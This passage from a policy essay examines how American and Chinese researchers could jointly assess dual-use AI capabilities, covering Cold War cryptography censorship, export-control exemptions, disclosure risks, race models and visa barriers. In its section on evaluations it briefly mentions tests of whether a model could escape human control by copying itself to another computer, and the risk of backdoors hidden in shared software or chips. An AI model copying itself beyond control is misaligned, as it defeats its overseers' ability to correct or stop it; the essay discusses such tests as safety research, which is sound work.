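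Knowing who funds research is not a reliable way to judge whether it meets the other conditions. A mathematician with a defence ministry grant may be free to publish every result and work with anyone. Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview with private money and for general use, but its staff cannot freely publish what they know about the model. Civil researchers can also lose access to foreign colleagues. Physics Today reports that in the 1980s the US government kept dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended.

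The freedoms to publish and to choose colleagues matter most for a joint finding, since the work consists of telling people in another country what a test showed. The finding can put both freedoms at risk. Once researchers announce that a capability would help someone build a weapon, officials may reasonably ask why the work is still open. They can classify it, which limits it to people with a security clearance, or require an export licence before anyone shares it abroad. Either way, the foreign members of the group could lose access to research they helped produce. Researchers who expect this have a reason to avoid looking for dangerous capabilities, or to describe a worrying result as harmless.

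In the United States, an executive order that President Reagan signed in 1982 required federal grant holders who believed their own results needed classification to protect them as if they were already classified. The current order, from 2009, keeps this duty. A grant holder who signs a finding that certain data are dangerous may therefore have given a reason to stop discussing them. Making a general statement that models can now do something carries less risk than sharing the prompts, code or laboratory steps behind it.

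### American cryptographers and the NSA

Cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, was the first field of computing in which American academics faced this problem. In the mid-1970s university researchers invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. Until then, few researchers outside the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had worked on cryptography.

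The agency feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, notice weaknesses in their old ones, or learn something about American codes. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), a case study for the US National Academies, explains that governments keep code machines for decades. Some American equipment then in use dated from soon after the Second World War. But businesses were beginning to depend on electronic messages and needed strong codes against fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could also harm national security.

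In 1977, shortly before a symposium that included several important papers on new cryptographic methods, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers received a letter warning that the talks might expose the speakers and the institute to prosecution under the arms export law. The writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA. The institute went ahead, although faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the presenters would have their universities' legal support. The government took no action. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

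The Patent Office restricted researchers more directly. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin's Milwaukee campus, had invented an encryption device, and in October 1977 the university applied for a patent. Six months later the office ordered him to keep the principles of his invention secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reason or end date, and didn't say whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After public protests, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order that October.

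These inventors lost the freedom to publish even though their purpose was civil. The orders also arrived after the inventors had finished the work, when they had the most to lose.

The NSA then turned to research grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of American basic science, had agreed in 1977 to send the NSA cryptography proposals for review, but would not accept objections without reasons. In 1980 Inman objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA, a leading public-key method. He wrote that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that they ask the NSA for funding instead.

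The NSF funded both Adleman and Rivest. Adleman's grant required him to report any results that might need classification and to delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. Rivest's university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objected to this wording and negotiated its own. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA whenever it sent them to other experts for comment.

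### The Public Cryptography Study Group

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up a nine-member group to look for a compromise. Its members were mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered making researchers submit every cryptography paper to the NSA before publication. They rejected this, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

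Under the system they recommended, the NSA would consult the technical societies about which topics to cover and invite authors to send it their manuscripts when submitting to a journal. It would reply promptly with any proposed cuts, changes or delays, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could still publish whatever they liked.

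By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers in this way. It saw a security problem in two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how both cases were resolved. This suggests that the agency considered most open work harmless, even on a very sensitive subject. The sample may be misleading, though, because authors who expected an objection could choose not to send their papers.

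Davida, the group's only dissenter, opposed any restraint, arguing that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to real systems. He also worried that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary. The NSA, by contrast, feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, would slip through, and that this would become more likely as companies drew more people into the field. It also disliked having the security review run at the same time as the journal's.

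Davida's objection about basic research was good. Public-key methods now protect online banking and shopping, and a censor in 1977 would have had to weigh that unknown benefit against a danger the NSA could see clearly. But his fear of compulsion did not come true in the voluntary system's first two years. The system was a reasonable bargain for its time, because it gave the agency a chance to explain itself and left the decision with the author.

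The NSA's review of cryptography papers would be much harder to copy in AI. Wallerstein notes that cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also used cryptography itself, so its reviewers understood what they read. AI researchers publish far more than any agency could review, and their papers cover capabilities from biology to hacking, which no single agency understands. The American physicists who held back fission papers in 1940 at least had a committee of their own colleagues to review them.

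Some authors of a joint finding are foreign, a complication the cryptographers never faced. If the NSA reviewed a US-Chinese manuscript before publication, the Chinese authors would have to explain to their government why an American intelligence agency saw it first. Beijing could ask for the same right, and the paper would then need to satisfy both governments. It would be simpler for the group to agree at the start on the kinds of detail it will never collect.

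### The rule for fundamental research

The cryptography dispute was part of a wider argument over whether Soviet spies were exploiting American science. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, concluded that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union but that open university research had contributed little. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recalls the panel's warning that "security through secrecy" would chill science and eventually weaken American security.

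Reagan largely accepted this in September 1985, when he signed National Security Decision Directive 189. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It distinguishes this from proprietary research, which a company keeps for its own use, and from industrial development and production. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". An agency that needs to control federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories must classify it, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant.

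The rule gives researchers a clear answer at the start of a project. An agency cannot leave the work unclassified and then quietly forbid a professor to discuss it with a foreign student. But the rule has two gaps. Agencies may review grants again while the research is under way, so a project that starts unclassified can later become classified. The directive also allows restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which include the export-control laws. Physics Today called this combination a loophole.

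Universities nevertheless treat the directive as protection from export controls. The Council on Governmental Relations, an association of research universities, described it that way in a handout for its members (COGR 2001). The association wanted the directive reaffirmed, and so read it generously. The legal protection comes from a matching exemption in the export regulations. Under the Commerce Department's wording, revised in 2016, information that arises from fundamental research needs no licence if the researchers intend to publish it and have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. The State Department's arms regulations have a narrower exemption, for research at American universities and colleges.

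Neither rule helps a company much with results it keeps to itself. The directive covers federally funded research, and the leading AI developers mostly fund their own. The Commerce Department's exemption can apply to a company, but only for work it intends to publish. Companies saw this problem early. An article on the *Militarily Critical Technologies List* describes a proposed export rule that would have left unclassified company research unrestricted unless it was subject to proprietary or "national security considerations". A Hewlett-Packard lawyer objected that nobody had explained what those considerations were.

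Suppose an engineer at an American AI company wants to tell a colleague in Beijing how an unreleased model combined several software flaws into one attack. Her company has not published the details and does not intend to. She may still be free to talk, because she needs the exemption only if the information is on a control list for China. But she would need a lawyer to find out, while a professor with a paper in press usually would not. As a result, the people most likely to notice a new capability are the least sure of their right to discuss it.

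Researchers can also lose the exemption by being cautious. Ekins and his colleagues left details out of their article on toxic molecules because they did not want to help a poisoner. Under the American export rules, details that researchers decide never to publish are no longer "intended to be published", so sharing them privately with a foreign partner could require a licence, even though publishing them might not. If a contract lets one side block publication for security reasons, the whole project could lose its exemption. American participants should therefore keep the right to publish the joint finding, and the two sides should exchange as little unpublished detail as they can.

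Both rules still seem to be in effect. No later president appears to have revoked the directive, and the Defense Department has reaffirmed it for research it funds, according to the Association of American Universities' *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. The export exemption has remained in place through several rounds of new controls on chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models, but exempted published ones. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. A future government could bring such a control back, and would probably exempt published parameters again.

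### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025, United Nations member states created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and tried to keep it civil by limiting its mandate to "the non-military domain". The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which sets the non-military limit, also allows no more than two members to share a nationality or an employer and requires all members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their judgement.

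The panel includes two members each from the United States and China and one from Russia. Yoshua Bengio is one of its two chairs. The panel's report does not need UN approval. It comes closer than any other official document to a standing joint finding by scientists from rival states, although the members agree with it only broadly and need not endorse every point.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) covers criminals who use AI in cyberattacks, novices who might misuse biotechnology, and open-weight models that nobody can recall after release. It states that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but that the actual risk of a deliberate pandemic remains poorly understood. It leaves out autonomous weapons and other military uses, and treats military misuse of chemical and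 biological technology as outside the panel's mandate.

The panel can therefore examine whether a model helps criminals break into networks, but not whether it helps an army do so. Its scientists can still assess the underlying skill, which is the same in both cases, and military planners can draw their own conclusions from the report. The panel is more limited by its job of synthesising existing research. Its mandate gives it no laboratory and no right to see unreleased models, so it depends on what developers and testing institutes choose to publish.

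The civil limit probably made the panel easier for governments to accept, but it did not persuade the United States. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reports that the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with China and Russia in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She objected to the UN's role in governing AI, so a narrower scientific remit would probably not have changed her vote.

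### The Stockholm programme

SIPRI and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) work on the route from civil AI to conflict, which the panel has to leave out. Boulanin and colleagues explain that negotiators of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel, excluded military AI, while diplomats who discuss autonomous weapons concentrate on systems that armies develop. Neither group has spent much time on civil models that somebody later turns into weapons.

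In 2022 the two organisations began a joint EU-funded project on this problem. UNODA's *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security* says they did so because civilian AI practitioners were too often unaware of how others could misuse their work and unsure what they could do about it. Between 2022 and 2025 the project held seven dialogues with mixed groups of experts, six closed roundtables with companies, five workshops for graduate students, four roundtables with professors and two public panels. More than 200 experts contributed. The organisers also wrote a handbook for lecturers to use in AI courses.

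Small and medium-sized companies commonly told the organisers that they rarely prioritised dual-use concerns and felt much less able than the large developers to deal with them. The large developers do take measures against misuse, but inconsistently, and some say little about how they assess risks. Most teaching material is in English and seldom connects AI with international security, except for weapons. These findings suggest who is likely to miss a dangerous capability. The drug designers in North Carolina were typical in that they had never thought about misuse until a Swiss laboratory asked them to.

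The project can discuss military misuse openly because no mandate forbids it. However, it was designed to raise awareness and collect views, and it did not test models. Its conclusions are those of the three authors and do not bind the experts they consulted. Boulanin and colleagues think that voluntary good practice will not be enough. They want governments to set minimum standards together, because a company that checks its products carefully bears a cost that its competitors can avoid.

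### Is there a civil side at all?

Many people who work on security would say that this care is wasted, because neither country has a separate civil AI sector. In China, military-civil fusion is a national strategy to move technology, people and money between the civil economy and the armed forces. Xi Jinping has chaired the commission in charge of it since 2017, and that year's national AI plan includes it. A 2017 law also requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Tsinghua, the main Chinese partner in the unofficial dialogues, does military research too. An American who explains a test to a Tsinghua professor therefore cannot know who else will learn about it.

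A Chinese sceptic could make much the same case about the United States. In mid-2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Earlier that year Google had dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. MIT, where Edelman works, runs Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre the Defense Department funds. Open publication can also help the other side's military directly. In 2024 researchers with links to the Chinese army described a military chatbot they had built from Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

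These policies may describe what governments want more than what they get. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, two American specialists on Chinese military technology, argued in 2021 that military-civil fusion was still largely an aspiration, that its managers struggled with bureaucratic barriers, and that it was partly modelled on American practice. This is a fair correction to the idea that every Chinese laboratory works for the army, but it is less reassuring to someone deciding whether to share a particular result, because the state can still demand it.

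A project can be civil even if the university or company behind it is not. Two professors from different countries can test an open-weight model with foundation money, publish the method and results, and use nothing from their universities' defence work. If both countries' armies read the paper, neither gains much over the other. This argument is strongest for harms that both governments fear, such as a novice making a virus. It is weaker for hacking, where the side with more skilled hackers could make better use of the same paper. It hardly applies to private conversations about an unreleased model, because outsiders can't check what the participants passed on.

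Refusing all contact also has drawbacks. In the ChinaFile essay *Can the U.S. Find a Balance between Scientific Openness and Security?* (2025), Yaqiu Wang of the University of Chicago accepts that Chinese espionage is a real threat and that some of the new American restrictions have good reasons behind them. But she argues that this threat should not lead to the wrongful persecution of Chinese scientists and students, many of whom came to the United States for its open research. An American university that excluded them would also lose many of the people best able to understand both countries' models.

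Both sides can use the four conditions to ask more precise questions than whether a partner is civil. Before a test, each participant could disclose any military funding, limits on publication, and duty to report to a government, much as candidates for the UN panel disclose their interests. Some would be unable to answer fully, and some might lie. But a partner who declares a defence grant and is free to publish is probably a safer choice than one with no declared military ties who cannot say who will approve the paper.

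## Secrecy: what participants can tell each other

Researchers who are free to publish still have to decide what to tell a foreign colleague before publication. Classification and export law settle part of this, but participants also know many things about AI models that are neither legally secret nor public. The May 2024 IAPS brief on Track II topics, by Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, covers two risks of sharing this knowledge, proliferation and unintended capability disclosure. These need different precautions, because leaving out technical details mostly prevents proliferation but does not prevent disclosure.

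### How sensitive information gets out

Proliferation can happen in a conversation entirely about safety. For example, developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This makes the model easier to steer, which reduces some risks, but it also makes the model more useful for whatever its owner wants to do. A rival who learned such a method could use it in weapons or in business. IAPS adds that proliferation might make accidents more likely, because a developer whose lead is shrinking has more reason to cut corners, and because the more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be careless.

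Other safety knowledge is easier to share. IAPS considers methods for noticing when a system behaves abnormally fairly safe to discuss, because they do little to make the system more capable. The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear weapon. The early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

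A participant may reveal a capability without her government's approval, either on purpose, to build trust, or by accident, for instance while describing which research her company is investing in. If rivals learn that a country is good at AI-based cyber defence, they may develop more sophisticated attacks or look for a strategy that does not rely on hacking. If they learn that its AI systems are fragile, they know what to attack. Governments sometimes reveal their own capabilities to calm a rival, and this has worked in the past, but a scientist who does so without approval cannot take the information back.

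### What a listener can infer

Participants can disclose a capability by choosing what to talk about. IAPS points out that if some of them keep stressing AI-designed biological weapons, the others may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that those participants' models have become better at biology. Precautions can have the same effect. Many companies do red teaming, which means asking people to attack a model to find its weaknesses. If a company has started red teaming for a particular danger, listeners may assume that its model could plausibly pose that danger.

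A sudden increase in safety measures suggests that a company thinks its models have become much riskier. Outsiders would struggle to notice some of these measures. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, for instance, provided for tighter security around a model's trained parameters and limits on which employees know what. A participant who mentions such a change in passing may reveal more than she intended.

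How much a listener learns depends on how much more often people with the capability behave in that way than people without it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that another laboratory has a capability. She thinks there is a 60% chance that its staff will raise the topic if they have the capability, and a 20% chance if they don't. Out of 100 such laboratories, 20 would have the capability and 80 would not. Staff from 12 of the 20 would raise the topic, and so would staff from 16 of the 80. If the staff raise the topic, the chance that their laboratory has the capability is 12 in 28, or 43%.

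The same calculation works for other behaviour. All the probabilities in this table are invented:

| What the listener observes | Probability if the laboratory has the capability | Probability if it does not | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff raise the topic | 60% | 20% | 43% |
| Staff do not raise the topic | 40% | 80% | 11% |
| Staff refuse to answer a question about it | 50% | 10% | 56% |
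| Staff cover the topic because a fixed agenda requires it | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Refusing to answer is a poor way to keep a secret if most people who refuse have something to hide. The US Navy's refusal to say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons worked better because the navy gave the same answer about every ship. Hints also add up. Suppose the listener, who now thinks there is a 43% chance that the laboratory has the capability, hears that it has suddenly tightened its security. If she thinks this is three times as likely if the laboratory has the capability as if it doesn't, her estimate rises to 69%, provided the two hints are independent.

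She may also be wrong about how the staff behave. Perhaps they raised biological weapons because they had just read a worrying paper. Some participants may want to look stronger than they are, and IAPS notes that claims about secret projects can be hard to check during a live discussion. It suggests debriefs after each meeting, which might help participants notice if they have formed a skewed impression of the other side.

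### Does knowing a rival's progress make a race worse?

Unintended disclosure could also affect how carefully the two sides develop AI. A developer who learns that a rival is close behind might skip safety work to stay ahead, but might feel less pressure to do so if the rival is far behind. Economists and political scientists have modeled this choice mathematically.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is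 the enmity between the teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability matters more and lowering s helps less.

For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Upper limit of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
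| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The teams are safest when they do not know their own capability, but people in a dialogue usually have some idea of what their own laboratory can do, so the last two columns are the useful ones for them to compare. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when that capability is low, while a team that knows both teams' capabilities cuts corners when the two are close. Which situation is more dangerous depends on enmity and on μ. Armstrong and colleagues simplify these results in their abstract, where they write that more knowledge increases the danger.

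In this model the team with the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) therefore lets the weaker of two states sometimes win. A state that leads by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50.

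When decisiveness is high, a state that knows its rival is close gains a lot by cutting corners, so public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. When decisiveness is lower, public knowledge is safer, mainly because weak states no longer take risks out of ignorance. In the main numerical example, which assumes high enmity, the switch comes when decisiveness (m) is about 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins roughly 65% of the time. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races become more decisive as they near the end and researchers learn what works. If so, disclosure would be safest early in the race.

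Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s, American officials believed Soviet boasts about long-range missiles and quickly built their own. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. They argue that credible information might have prevented this buildup. By contrast, the Soviet satellite Sputnik was a public demonstration by a close rival, and it started the space race. These cases make the two effects easier to understand, but they are weak evidence because the researchers chose them to fit the model. The missile case also involved a bluff, which is not possible in the model.

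Both models also make the strong assumptions that each side acts as a single person who maximises expected utility, knows the odds, and chooses its level of safety only once. The sides therefore have no later round in which to punish each other for cutting corners or keep an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the assumption of a single choice. In its model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can sometimes hold each other to a safe pace, partly because each knows that the other could start racing again.

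This restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product. Suppose both firms have agreed to develop at half speed and one secretly goes at full speed. If its rival finds out six months later, the cheating firm is ahead by three months of full-speed work. A longer delay makes cheating more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour transparency about internal capabilities, which is nearly the opposite of the advice in the 2013 abstract. They assume that firms care only about profit, but think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

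The models disagree largely because teams use information differently in each. In a single race, a team uses it to judge whether cutting corners is worthwhile. In a continuing race, each side can also use it to check whether the other is keeping its word. Even then, transparency may not be enough to stop firms from racing. *Racing to Ruin*, another model of competing firms, finds that racing can become unavoidable when a firm doubts whether its rival is rational.

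Experimental evidence is thinner. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants' position in the race and their rivals' behaviour influenced their unsafe choices, while their general taste for risk did not significantly predict those choices. This is a reason to doubt that a country will slow down when it learns it is behind. But the participants were playing a game, and a small gap may affect people differently from a hopeless one.

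IAPS concludes that national security is a much stronger reason to worry about disclosure than racing is, which seems right. IAPS also argues that a race is particularly intense when each side overestimates the other, because both then compete with a rival stronger than the real one. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Security agencies tend to assume the worst, so overestimates may be the more common mistake. But governments may also underestimate, since IAPS notes that the success of ChatGPT seems to have surprised many of them. Nobody can tell in advance whether a leak will correct an overestimate or an underestimate.

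### Safer and riskier areas of cooperation

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list four risks of joint safety research:

1. It could advance the most capable AI systems in general, including their harmful capabilities.
2. It could help a rival's strategic capabilities more than one's own.
3. It could expose other sensitive information, such as how a country's digital infrastructure works.
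4. It could give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then rate four areas of research against these risks:

| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps a rival catch up or get ahead | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
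| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but they do not rank all four. They stress that rivals need not avoid the harder areas. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and good practices, and infrastructure is the shared hardware and software that researchers use. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they may miss risks that worry Beijing because none of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution.

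Evaluations matter most for identifying dual-use capabilities. They measure a model instead of improving it, but testers have to bring out the model's best performance, or they will underestimate the danger. The methods for doing this, called elicitation techniques, can be valuable in themselves. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build this instruction into their models. Similarly, if a tester explains how she got a model to find more software flaws, others could use her method to find more flaws too.

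A good test can also guide someone trying to build the capability, because it shows whether each change to a model brings them closer. Specialists who design tests for weapons also need to know which steps are difficult, and governments have good reasons to keep that knowledge from other countries. If the two sides test a model together, a partner may also get access to the model and the test equipment, and could tamper with either. Bucknall and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could do this completely undetected.

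IAPS distinguishes offensive evaluations from evasive ones. Offensive evaluations test whether a model could help someone attack, for instance with a biological weapon. Evasive evaluations test whether a model could escape human control, for instance by copying itself to another computer. IAPS recommends sharing technical details only about evasive evaluations, because it is harder to see how a rival could use an escaping model as a weapon. Bucknall and colleagues reach a similar view of sensitive tests, but this is not independent support, because they cite the IAPS brief and one of them works at IAPS.

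The recommendation is sensible for talks about losing control of AI, but it rules out much of the information needed for a finding on dual-use capabilities, because a test of whether a model helps a novice make a virus is an offensive evaluation. IAPS suggests that a country might prefer its rivals to be bad at measuring their own offensive capabilities, because they would then find it harder to plan attacks. But when the threat comes from terrorists or criminals, that ignorance is dangerous to everyone, because a developer may release a model without knowing that it helps poisoners.

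Some parts of evaluation work carry less risk. Researchers can discuss how to tell whether a model saw the test questions during training, which would inflate its score. They can also share the software that runs tests without sharing the tests themselves. The international network of AI safety institutes did this in a pilot exercise with two programs, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Common software would make it easier to compare American and Chinese scores, though researchers would still have to decide which harmful skills to test.

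### Why public information is often too old

The simplest precaution is to discuss only published information, which IAPS recommends for most topics. Participants who discuss a published paper reveal little beyond what rivals can already read. But IAPS repeatedly concedes that discussions would be more productive if participants could also mention what they have seen in unreleased models.

Published evidence often arrives too late to settle whether the newest models are dangerous, as it did in the Boston virus trial. If an American and a Chinese group had met while Anthropic was still testing Claude Mythos Preview internally, and had shared only published results, they could not have discussed the most important new capability in the field.

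How much this matters depends on who might misuse the model. A novice or a small criminal gang can generally use only models that are already available, so a test of an open-weight model from a few months ago may be recent enough. A state may have access to its own companies' unreleased models, which public evidence does not cover. Defenders benefit most from a warning before release, when they still have time to repair their systems. To assess the risk from states and to warn defenders early, participants need some way to use private knowledge without disclosing it.

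### Partial remedies

A fixed agenda prevents listeners from learning anything from the choice of topics, provided the agenda itself reveals nothing. If one side asks to add a capability a week before the meeting, the request is a hint. Organisers can avoid this by taking the topics from a document that both sides could read beforehand, such as the capability categories in a company's published safety framework. Participants may still reveal something by how long or how precisely they speak. Short written answers in a common format would help, but they would reduce some of the frankness that makes unofficial talks useful.

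Participants can also report results without methods, which makes proliferation much less likely. But a government may want to hide the result itself, so this does little to prevent capability disclosure. Participants can reveal less by reporting coarser results. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other fly over their territory with certified sensors whose resolution is fixed in advance. AI researchers could similarly agree to report only whether a model passed a threshold, not its score.

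With this remedy, the other side cannot check the claim, which was also the problem with the American statement on denatured plutonium in 1946. Verifiable audits could help in future by having a laboratory provide evidence, such as a cryptographic proof, that it reported a test result accurately. Bucknall and colleagues list such audits as a subject that rivals could work on together.

Harmless stand-in tasks, such as those in the Boston trial, keep dangerous details out of the discussion. If weapons specialists chose the tasks, however, their choices could reveal which steps they consider hardest, so the two sides could choose tasks from the open scientific literature instead. Stand-in tasks also do not hide elicitation techniques, because a prompt that helps a model plan harmless laboratory work may well help it plan harmful work.

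Another approach is to agree on a rule and let each laboratory apply it privately. The two sides could use an open-weight model to decide what score on a public test a model must exceed to count as dual-use. Each laboratory could then test its unreleased models and warn its own government or delay a release, without telling the foreign participants anything. This avoids most of the conflict between secrecy and up-to-date evidence, but outsiders would have to trust the laboratory to run the test properly and act on the result.

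A trusted third party could collect confidential answers and publish only a combined one, for example that at least one laboratory has seen a certain capability. If only two laboratories took part, one that answered no would then know that the other had answered yes. The method works much better with ten. If a laboratory that answered no thinks each of the other nine independently has a 20% chance of having the capability, hearing that at least one answered yes raises its estimate for any particular one only to 23%. But if the laboratories came from two countries, a government that knew all its own had answered no would still learn that the other country had the capability.

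Both governments would have to accept the third party, which would be an attractive target for spies. A technical alternative is a secure evaluation environment, in which a computer runs the test without revealing the questions to the model's owner. Bucknall and colleagues report that early trials suggest this is possible. But American and Chinese researchers would have to trust the hardware and software, either of which could contain a backdoor. Publishing the code and paying people to find flaws in it would reduce that risk but not rule out tampering with the chips.

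## Visas and exit permits: who can attend

Rules about what participants may say are of little use if the best-informed people cannot attend. The host country can refuse them entry, and their own government can stop them from leaving. A conference or company may also have to exclude them because of their nationality or employer, even if nobody has to travel. AI researchers faced all three barriers in 2026.

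### Permission to enter

The main American rule aimed at Chinese researchers is Proclamation 10043, which President Trump announced in May 2020. According to the immigration law firm Fragomen, it stops Chinese citizens from entering on F (student) or J (exchange visitor) visas for graduate study or research if they have had links with bodies that support China's policy of military-civil fusion. Undergraduates, permanent residents and the spouses of US citizens are exempt, as are people in fields that would not advance that policy. The US government does not publish a list of these bodies, so an applicant may not know whether her old university is one of them.

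By September 2020 the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation. Its spokeswoman, quoted in The Express Tribune, called the people affected "a small subset" of Chinese students and researchers. The rule stayed in force after Trump's first term. In 2024 The PIE News, an education news site, described a Chinese doctoral student working on AI for transport who had been in the United States since 2018. When she visited her family in China, the US government cited the proclamation and refused her a visa to return. She had to continue remotely and could not finish her doctorate.

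Such cases seem to be rare. The U.S. State Department's *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities* lists 1,102 temporary visa applications refused under presidential proclamations in the year to September 2024. That figure covers every such proclamation and every nationality, so it is an upper limit for refusals under Proclamation 10043. Officials refused another 136 on grounds of espionage, sabotage or technology transfer. They refused about 810,000 because the application did not meet the legal requirements, a category that includes missing documents and unfinished security checks. Applicants overcame about 672,000 refusals of this type in the same year. Some of those refusals dated from earlier years, but most refusals in this category are evidently delays, which can still cause a scientist to miss a meeting.

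People who fly in for a two-day dialogue normally apply for a B visa, which is for short business or tourist visits and is not covered by the proclamation. In fiscal year 2025, the U.S. State Department refused B visas to 20% of Chinese applicants, 40% of Russians, 62% of Iranians and 6% of Japanese, according to its *Adjusted Refusal Rate*. If five invited Chinese scientists each had the average chance, independently of one another, all five would get visas only about a third of the time. Their odds are probably better than that, because the average includes many applicants whom officials suspect of planning to stay, and a professor with a job and family at home should raise less suspicion. The rates are also hard to compare between countries. Britain's is also 20%, but most British visitors don't need a visa, so those who apply are unusual.

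Student visas affect joint research more slowly. Doctoral students run many of the experiments in university laboratories, and those from China often know people in both countries. Caixin's *U.S. Student Visas for Chinese and Indian Nationals Plummet Under Trump* (2026) reports that the United States issued over a third fewer F-1 visas, the main type for students, to Chinese applicants in the summer of 2025 than a year earlier. Alexander's *International enrollment in American higher ed declined in 2025* (2026) cites a count by Inside Higher Ed that puts the fall for all of 2025 at 28%. Among overseas students of all nationalities, postgraduate enrolment fell by 12% in 2025-26 while undergraduate enrolment rose by 2%, according to Times Higher Education's *Visa concerns blamed as overseas student numbers fall by fifth in US*.

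These figures do not show how many people the United States refused, because some students may have decided not to apply. The State Department gave them reason to hesitate in May 2025, when it announced that it would "aggressively revoke" the visas of certain Chinese students, especially those with Communist Party links or in "critical fields", according to the Migration Policy Institute. Three months later Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice as many as were then in the country. By January 2026 the department had revoked 8,000 student visas of all nationalities, according to the Association of American Universities.

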